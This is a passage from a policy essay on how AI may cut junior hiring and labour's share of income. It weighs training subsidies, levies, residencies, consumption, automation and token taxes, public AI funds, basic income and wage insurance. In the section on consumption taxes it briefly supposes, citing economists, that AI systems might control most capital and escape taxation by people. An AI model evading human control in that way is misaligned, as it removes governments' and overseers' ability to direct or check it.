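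France spent about €14,700 of public money per apprentice in 2023, compared with €4,700 in Germany, where employers receive almost no subsidy for hiring apprentices. France has since cut its payments. OFCE (2026), another French research institute, reports that new apprenticeships fell by 7.7% in higher education in 2025, but by only 0.7% at secondary level. This suggests that the subsidy had been supporting some higher-education apprenticeships, although a weaker job market also contributed to the fall.

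### Training levies

A levy addresses the problem of firms hiring workers whom other firms have paid to train. In the United Kingdom, employers with a yearly pay bill above £3 million pay 0.5% of the amount over that threshold, so a firm with a pay bill of £10 million pays £35,000. The firm can recover the money only by spending it on approved training.

The levy money pays for courses and assessment but not wages, so it would cover less than half of the novice's shortfall in the invented example. Firms can also spend it on people who are already skilled. British employers often used it for management courses for existing staff, and the government is withdrawing funding from 16 types of apprenticeship by December 2026, including Team Leader and Chartered Manager, according to HRreview's *Managers lose funding as £3,000 grants drive youth hiring push*. The York and North Yorkshire Combined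 Authority reports that the number of young people starting apprenticeships has fallen by 40% in a decade. The levy existed for most of that decade and did not prevent the fall.

A levy on pay also makes employing people slightly more expensive relative to using AI. Molly Kinder avoids this problem in Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* by proposing that firms pay into a fund when they automate entry-level jobs. But it would be hard to decide how much each firm owes. A start-up that had never hired juniors might pay nothing, while an older competitor that replaced its juniors with AI would have to pay.

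### Residencies outside medicine

Kinder would spend the fund on posts modelled on medical residencies, in which new doctors treat patients under supervision and gradually gain independence. A junior lawyer would sit in on negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and later lead cases. A senior lawyer would review her decisions. This would replace the practice junior lawyers used to get from routine work, but it would take up a lot of senior lawyers' time and bring in less money from clients.

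In the United States, taxpayers help pay for doctors' training through Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, which spends well over $10 billion a year on it. Some of the training posts Medicare supports would probably exist anyway. Since Congress capped their number in 1997, hospitals have added many more at their own expense. Kinder doesn't think taxpayers should fund white-collar training in the same way.

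Residencies work in medicine partly because doctors can't practise independently without postgraduate training. Consultants need no licence, so a consulting firm could skip the residency and hire another firm's trainees. Residencies would be easier to introduce in law, at least in places that already require supervised experience, such as England and Wales, where solicitors need two years of it to qualify.

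### Letting novices pay later

A novice who can't pay for training now could agree to work for less afterwards. Kellogg Insight mentions this option, along with government grants or loans, in its article on Garicano and Rayo's model. In the invented example, repaying the $129,000 would take her whole pay increase of $20,000 a year for about six and a half years.

The firm would need a way to keep her until then, such as a contract that makes her repay the cost of her training if she quits. Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied such contracts at a large US trucking firm in *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (2017). The contracts reduced quitting and made training more profitable for the firm, but Hoffman and Burks estimate that drivers were worse off than they would have been without a contract. Someone who would owe thousands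 of dollars for leaving can't easily escape a bad manager or accept a better offer. California has banned most such contracts signed since January 2026, with exceptions that include approved apprenticeships.

A loan with repayments that depend on earnings would leave her free to change employers. If she repaid half of her pay increase, or $10,000 a year, she would clear the debt in about 13 years, ignoring interest. But if AI took over her work after five years, the lender would have recovered only $50,000. Private lenders would charge for that risk or refuse to lend, so the government would probably have to bear the risk.

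Schools that offer these loans can also mislead students. BloomTech, a US coding school, took 17% of graduates' income until they had made 24 monthly payments or paid $30,000. In 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned it from consumer lending for deceiving students about the cost of its loans and about their chances of getting a job.

### Changing what juniors do

Soundararajan, in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, recommends that senior staff keep giving juniors work that AI could do faster. This may be the simplest response because it needs no new institution, but the firm gives up some of the time AI would have saved, and senior staff with deadlines have little reason to wait for juniors to finish.

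Many firms would rather have juniors check AI's work. This is useful to the firm, but beginners often lack the judgement to do it well. McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI* suggests that juniors try the task first, compare their attempt with the AI's, and discuss the differences with a manager. At one property company, junior staff walk around a neighbourhood and write their own assessment of the market before they see the AI's.

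McKinsey cites clinical studies in which doctors' later diagnoses barely improved when they were given a language model, but improved considerably when they had to compare their reasoning with the model's. In another experiment, first-year medical students practised on AI-generated cases for five days, with automated feedback. They then did better than second-year students at diagnosing the conditions they had practised, and still did two weeks later. The experiment shows that practice with quick feedback works, but not that the first-years gained a year's worth of general skill.

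McKinsey also suggests that firms measure a junior's progress by how much closer their work gets to the AI's. That could be misleading, because the junior's work also gets closer if they learn to copy the AI's mistakes. An experienced person still has to judge which of the two is right.

In a proposal described by McKinsey, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft suggest that a senior engineer would work with a small group of juniors as they use AI, watching which suggestions the juniors accept and what they misjudge. Both men admit that juniors reduce a team's output at first, but still want companies to make juniors' growth an explicit goal.

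Simulations take less of senior colleagues' time and can include rare problems. Bank of America is using them to give junior bankers experience they would once have gained from routine work. The bank has to pay for this practice because no client does.

Rayo also wants universities to teach more general principles, so that from their first day at work graduates can do things AI can't. That would move some of the cost of training from firms to students and taxpayers. But lectures mostly teach codified knowledge, which AI seems to replace most easily, so universities would probably need to offer more supervised practice too.

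### What employers have done

Some large companies have announced that they will hire more juniors. IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in 2026, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so the company had rewritten them. IBM's junior developers used to spend 34 hours a week coding and now spend more time with clients or on new products. IBM also counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level, so not all of the new jobs will go to graduates.

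LaMoreaux mainly argues that companies without juniors have to poach mid-level staff at a 30% premium, which is $30,000 a year on a $100,000 salary. A firm that spent $129,000 training its own employee would need to keep her for a little over four years afterwards to save money.

Fortune (2026) reports that Dropbox planned to expand its internship and graduate programmes by 25% because young workers are good at using AI. The IT company Cognizant said in 2025 that it was hiring more graduates than ever, because AI tools let them do more advanced work and become experts faster. Bank of America is taking on nearly 4,000 interns and graduates in 2026, about the same as in 2025.

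*Business Insider* reported in August 2025 that the accounting firm PwC planned to cut its hiring of US graduates by about a third over three years, and had told staff in a presentation that AI was one of the reasons. At Anthropic, juniors make up a smaller share of technical hires than before.

India's largest IT firms together grew by only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year, according to an *Economic Times* report cited in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take this as a sign that demand for beginners has collapsed, but the figure doesn't show how many juniors these firms hired, because a firm that hires 10,000 graduates and loses 10,000 experienced staff doesn't grow either.

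Announcements are a poor guide to the overall trend. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior recruiters that McKinsey cites, nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to decrease hiring. Yet in June, ADP's payroll records showed young people's employment in exposed occupations falling further behind. A third of employers in the survey also said that AI had already reduced the tasks juniors learn from.

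### What governments have done

The UK government has put money into hiring young people in general. In March 2026, McFadden (2026), the work and pensions secretary, announced almost £1 billion for jobs and training, on top of £1.5 billion already promised. Employers receive £3,000 for hiring an 18- to 24-year-old who has spent six months looking for work while claiming universal credit, the main state benefit. The government expects this to support 60,000 people over three years and cost about £180 million. It is also extending a scheme of fully subsidised jobs to people aged 22 to 24.

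Since October 2026, employers too small to pay the levy have also been able to claim £2,000 for each new apprentice aged 16 to 24. Only new employees count, which should prevent the most common abuse in Australia. That month, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Over 100,000 job and training opportunities a year* (2026) set out a joint plan with businesses in growing industries, though its total includes work experience as well as jobs.

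These grants mostly help young people who are out of work or starting an apprenticeship. An employer wouldn't get the £3,000 for hiring a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works full-time in a café, even though she has lost her route to becoming an expert.

In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to plan for more than a million new apprentices, with an emphasis on skilled trades. Since July 2026, low-income students have been able to use federal Pell Grants for job training courses as short as eight weeks. Neither measure does much for junior office workers, who need supervised practice more than another course.

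The European Union leaves most training policy to its member states. In March 2024, the European Commission proposed a directive to stop employers from passing off ordinary jobs as traineeships. The directive would protect trainees but would not create more traineeships.

Singapore's scheme targets new graduates more directly. In 2025, the government announced up to 800 traineeships of three to six months, and it pays 70% of the trainee's allowance at private firms. The traineeships can help someone get a first job, but six months is too short to make anyone an expert.

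### Would this solve the right problem?

If weak demand or high interest rates explain most of the fall in junior hiring, training subsidies would not address the main problem. A firm with too few customers has little for a beginner to do, whoever pays for her training. Young people would then gain more from policies that raise demand throughout the economy. *Budget 2026 and the labour market* (Institute for Employment Studies, 2026) reports that UK vacancies were still falling in October and hiring was still weak.

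A wage subsidy can help whether a slump or AI has reduced the hiring of beginners, but the cause affects how long it should last. After a slump, the government can withdraw it once hiring recovers. If AI has permanently reduced the value of beginners' work, firms may stop training as soon as the subsidy ends. France introduced its higher payments as part of a recovery plan in 2020 and is still scaling them back six years later.

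The opposite objection is that AI may soon do senior work too, so the money would train people for jobs that are about to disappear. If each extra completed apprenticeship costs A$80,000, as in Australia, a worker whose training adds A$20,000 a year to the economy would need to use it for four years to cover that. This seems likely for someone starting a two-year apprenticeship now, but much less certain for someone who won't do senior work until 2042.

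Governments can limit this risk by funding one year's intake at a time. If AI starts doing senior work reliably, they can stop paying for new places within a year. But if they fund no places and AI doesn't become that reliable, they can't quickly produce people with 15 years' experience. The case for public money is therefore strongest in fields where expertise takes many years to acquire and AI's mistakes are hard to detect, provided that firms in those fields have stopped training enough people.

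## What could share out income if more of it goes to capital?

Governments already share out income by taxing it and spending the money on benefits and public services. In the US, taxes on labour provide about three-quarters of federal revenue, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If AI moves income from labour to capital, governments could lose revenue just as more people need help.

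Suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to labour and 40 to capital. The government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If 5 then moves from labour to capital, it collects 16.5 + 6.75 = 23.25. Revenue falls by 0.75% of national income, which is the amount that moved multiplied by the gap between the two tax rates. If the economy also grew by a little over 3%, the government would collect as much as before.

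Public services become more expensive as an economy grows, however, because the pay of teachers and nurses tends to rise with everyone else's. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models both effects for the European Union, where taxes take 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. Labour's share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, which costs governments about 0.8% of the economy's income. If public services grow in line with demand, budget deficits rise by 0.87% of income.

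If governments instead provide only the same services as before, deficits fall by about 1.5% of income, but patients and pupils get nothing from the growth. Governments could also close the gap by raising pensions and benefits only in line with prices or wages, but pensioners and claimants would then bear the cost.

### Shifting taxes from work to spending

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend that, for today's economy, governments tax labour and consumption but not the normal return on capital, which is the minimum return that persuades people to invest. Taxing that return leaves the economy with less equipment.

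Labour taxes would bring in less as labour's share fell, however high the rate. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise is

maximum revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how much less people work when taxes reduce their take-home pay. The table uses an assumed value of 0.5, so a 1% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 0.5%.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
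|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

Taxes in the United States raise about 25% of GDP. If labour's share of income fell to 30%, a government that taxed only labour would have to take about 83% of people's pay to raise that much.

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if labour's share gets very low. These taxes reach people who live off their wealth, and they don't penalise saving. With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $125 can buy goods worth $100 now, or invest the money at 10% and buy goods worth $110 next year. Waiting still gets them 10% more goods, whereas a 25% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 7.5%.

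Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax on its own takes a larger share of it. Paying the revenue back to households in equal amounts reverses this. Suppose one household buys goods worth $20,000 and another buys $180,000 worth. At 25%, they pay $5,000 and $45,000 in tax. If each gets back $25,000, the first household gains $20,000 and the second loses $20,000. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a consumption tax used in this way reduces inequality without discouraging investment.

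Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax replacing all US taxes would need a rate of about 37.5%, even without any new spending, and high rates encourage evasion. Retired people would pay tax when they spent savings from wages that had already been taxed, while billionaires could put off paying for decades by not spending their wealth.

Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems eventually controlled most capital and reinvested what they produced instead of supplying it to people. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose an annual tax on AI capital. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxation would be of much use by then, since AI systems that people no longer controlled might not let anyone tax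 them.

### Taxing machines like people

Taxing labour more heavily than capital also gives firms a reason to automate. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that US taxes took 25.5% to 33.5% of labour income, but only about 10% of the return on software and equipment in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

Suppose a clerk would do a task for $70 after tax, and the owner of a machine would do it for $76 after tax. If the government takes 30% of the clerk's pay and 5% of the machine owner's return, the firm has to pay $100 for the clerk but only $80 for the machine. The firm therefore automates the task, even though the clerk would be cheaper without taxes.

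Acemoglu and his co-authors calculate that the best US tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. They estimate that moving to those rates would raise employment by 4.0% and labour's share by 0.8 percentage points. More equal rates would also protect revenue if income shifts to capital. In the first example, a 24% tax on a total income of 100 raises 24 however that income is split between labour and capital.

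This advice conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's, partly because Acemoglu and his co-authors consider only taxes on labour and capital. A government that can also tax consumption can tax wealthy people without discouraging investment. The United States has no general federal consumption tax, so the case for taxing equipment more heavily is stronger there than in Europe. But Congress lowered the tax on equipment in 2025, when it permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it.

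### Taxing AI use

In the summer of 2026, three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, introduced a bill to tax AI use directly. The tax would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and care. Bill Gates has also called for taxes on tokens and robots.

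A tax like this can raise money or protect jobs, but it can't do much of both. Suppose a person charges $200 to prepare a tax return, an AI service charges $150, and customers choose the cheaper one. In the table, the AI company adds the whole tax to its price.

| Tax on AI | Price with AI | Who does the work | Saving for the customer | Tax raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150.00 | AI | $50.00 | $0 |
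| 3% | $154.50 | AI | $45.50 | $4.50 |
| 40% | $210.00 | The person | $0 | $0 |

A 3% tax would save very few jobs, while a 40% tax would save the preparer's job but everyone else would still pay $200. Lower prices are one of the main ways AI could raise workers' living standards, so a high tax would delay some of their gains.

Customers would pay most of the tax if AI companies competed and already charged little more than their costs. A company with few competitors probably already charges close to what customers are willing to pay, so it would bear more of the tax itself.

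Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers use AI for themselves. Taxing the tokens a hospital uses to schedule operations would make care more expensive and discourage a useful investment. Value-added taxes already avoid this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases. Firms that could run a freely available model on their own computers could also easily escape a tax on business use, because there would be no sale to tax.

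Acemoglu and his co-authors make the best case for taxing business use of AI. They find that if the government can't correct the gap between labour and capital taxes, a tax of about 10% on automating further tasks would raise employment by 1.1% and labour's share of income by 1.9 percentage points. The economy would lose little, because the tax would stop only automation that cuts costs by less than about 10%. But tax officials would struggle to distinguish machines that take over people's tasks from machines that do things people could never have done.

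Other models support a tax on automation only under certain conditions. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) supports taxing robots only until today's routine workers retire, because younger people can choose other occupations. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero under its main assumptions. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs.

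The House referred Casar's bill to two committees, according to the U.S. Congress record. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In the Senate, Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and less generous tax rules for data centres, and Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use.

### Taxing profits and wealth

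OpenAI itself suggested in April 2026 that governments rely more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, as Fortune (2026) reported. The best argument for taxing profits is that some are larger than necessary to attract investment. In the earlier example, a developer without competitors charged an insurer 95 for a service that cost 10 to run. If the government took half of the 85 profit, the developer would still make money by selling the service.

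A large profit can also be the reward for a risky investment. Suppose five companies each spend 10 developing a model, four fail, and the fifth earns 60. The winner makes a profit of 50, but the five together make only 10. If the government takes half of the winner's profit and gives the losers nothing back, the five lose 15 overall.

AI developers also have little profit to tax so far. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Cutting those breaks would raise money sooner, though it might slow the building of data centres.

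A wealth tax would reach shareholders whose fortunes grow even when they sell nothing. For someone earning 5% a year on their wealth, a 2% annual tax takes 40% of the return. But private companies are hard to value, and their owners can emigrate. Weinzierl thinks economists may underrate taxes on capital because they look mainly at the effect on investment. If a few owners become extremely rich, taxing them might help persuade everyone else that the economic system is legitimate.

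**When capital can leave.** A single country has limited power to tax capital that can move abroad. If investors can earn 5% after tax elsewhere, a country that takes a fifth of their returns will attract investment only in projects that return at least 6.25% before tax. Firms drop the other projects, so workers have less equipment and earn less. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite an estimate, based on comparisons within the United States, that workers bear 35% of the cost of corporate taxes.

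Countries that buy their AI from abroad can also lose tax revenue if the income from it goes to foreign owners. In the model by Bastani and colleagues, deficits rise by 2.9% of income rather than 0.87% if foreigners own all the machines that automation adds and EU governments tax only their own residents' capital income. Taxing the income where firms use the machines reduces the rise to 0.8%, although foreign investors might then invest less.

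International agreements could reduce competition over tax rates, but they are fragile. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026, they exempted US-based groups from its main rules.

### Giving everyone a share of AI companies

Governments could also own some of the capital and pay out the returns. Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as insurance, because it would pay most if AI took over much of the economy and least if AI disappointed. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so a fund that bought AI shares at market prices would earn unusually high returns only if AI companies beat those expectations.

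Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would acquire shares in AI companies through a tax instead of buying them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes his bill, under which AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of 50% in shares. The fund would vote on company decisions and spend up to 5% of the shares' value each year. Sanders estimates that each person would initially receive about $1,000 a year.

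Paying $1,000 a year to about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would need shares worth $6.8 trillion, so the AI businesses covered by the tax would have to be worth at least $13.6 trillion. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable.

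Existing shareholders would bear the tax. It couldn't discourage investments they had already made, but investors might expect the government to repeat it. The bill includes rules to stop companies from moving abroad. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, although President Trump has also spoken of giving the public a stake in AI companies. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, financed partly by contributions from AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026).

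The Alaska Permanent Fund shows that such a fund can last. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that the dividend hadn't reduced overall employment, though it had raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But politicians can cut the payments, and since 2016 state politicians have kept them below the level set by the original formula to spend more on public services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, but it bought less than a third as much.

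Individual accounts are harder for politicians to take money from, but they take a long time to build up. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If that money grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 in today's money when the child turns 18, which is far too little to replace a wage.

### Cash payments and wage insurance

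Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that a large and permanent fall in demand for labour would probably require long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Cash reaches people at once and lets them decide what they need, but giving $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of GDP.

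Trials suggest that payments of this size reduce work only modestly. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The first group were 2 percentage points less likely to work, worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and had about $1,500 less a year in income from other sources. A smaller German trial that paid €1,200 a month to 122 people living alone found no drop in working hours.

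People in these trials knew that the money would stop, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. Nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the payments. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how a permanent income would affect a whole country, and even weaker evidence of how it would affect an economy with little work to give up.

In *AI, Automation and Taxation*, Bastani and Waldenström (2024) warn that a basic income could weaken incentives to work. Weinzierl would rather subsidise work, including work that is unpaid today but means a lot to people. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they choose for themselves, such as daily structure or a more stable society.

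**Wage insurance** pays laid-off workers part of the difference when they take a job with lower pay. A US scheme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade paid half of the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A machinist who went from $40,000 a year to $30,000 would have received $5,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

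A similar scheme could help people whom AI pushes into lower-paid work, as long as other work is available. It would not help a graduate who never gets a first job, because she has no earlier wage to insure.

### Bargaining and competition

Taxes and payments share out income after people have earned it. Stronger unions could change what employers pay, and they can bargain over AI directly. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that stops studios from making them use AI. But a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so unions may have the least power where AI is most capable. Contracts like this also protect existing members better than newcomers.

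Giving workers seats on company boards may raise pay less than unions hope. In 1994, Germany exempted new companies from a rule that required certain firms to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared companies founded before and after the change. Worker representation didn't raise pay relative to other firms. Companies that had it invested more, and a larger share of their income went to capital.

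In November 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal announced a plan that would require AI companies to get federal charters, as banks do, and to give board seats to unions and public-interest groups, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan would also require the largest technology companies to separate their AI businesses from their other platforms.

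Competition can share out the gains from AI without a new tax, as in the insurer example. But cheaper AI could also replace people sooner, and breaking up companies might leave some too small to pay for training new models. If a public fund owned half of every AI company, any competition policy that lowered their profits would also lower the public's dividends.

### The case for waiting

AI has probably caused little of the recent fall in labour's share. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far (Reuters, 2026). If high profits in oil, drugs and retail explain more of the fall, a tax on tokens would not reach those profits. Governments can also respond quickly with taxes they already have. Korinek and Lockwood note that many countries have large consumption taxes and exempt much retirement saving, so relying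 more on consumption taxes would not be very disruptive.

Barr nevertheless urged the country to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions". He had said in July that tax and competition policy could help share the gains from AI, but that these were decisions for other policymakers. Some preparations, such as building a system to collect a new consumption tax, take years. Waiting could also make public ownership more expensive, because AI shares will cost more if the technology succeeds. And if wealth becomes more concentrated in the meantime, its owners may have more power to block a tax. Sanders says talks with AI companies are already harder because the companies can spend money against their opponents in elections.

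Governments could pass a law now that takes effect only if conditions get worse, as the higher rates in Casar's bill would. Unemployment would be a poor trigger, because labour's share can fall while everyone keeps their job. Labour's share itself would be a better one, but statisticians revise it repeatedly and a jump in oil prices can push it down. An average over several years would reduce both problems but respond more slowly.
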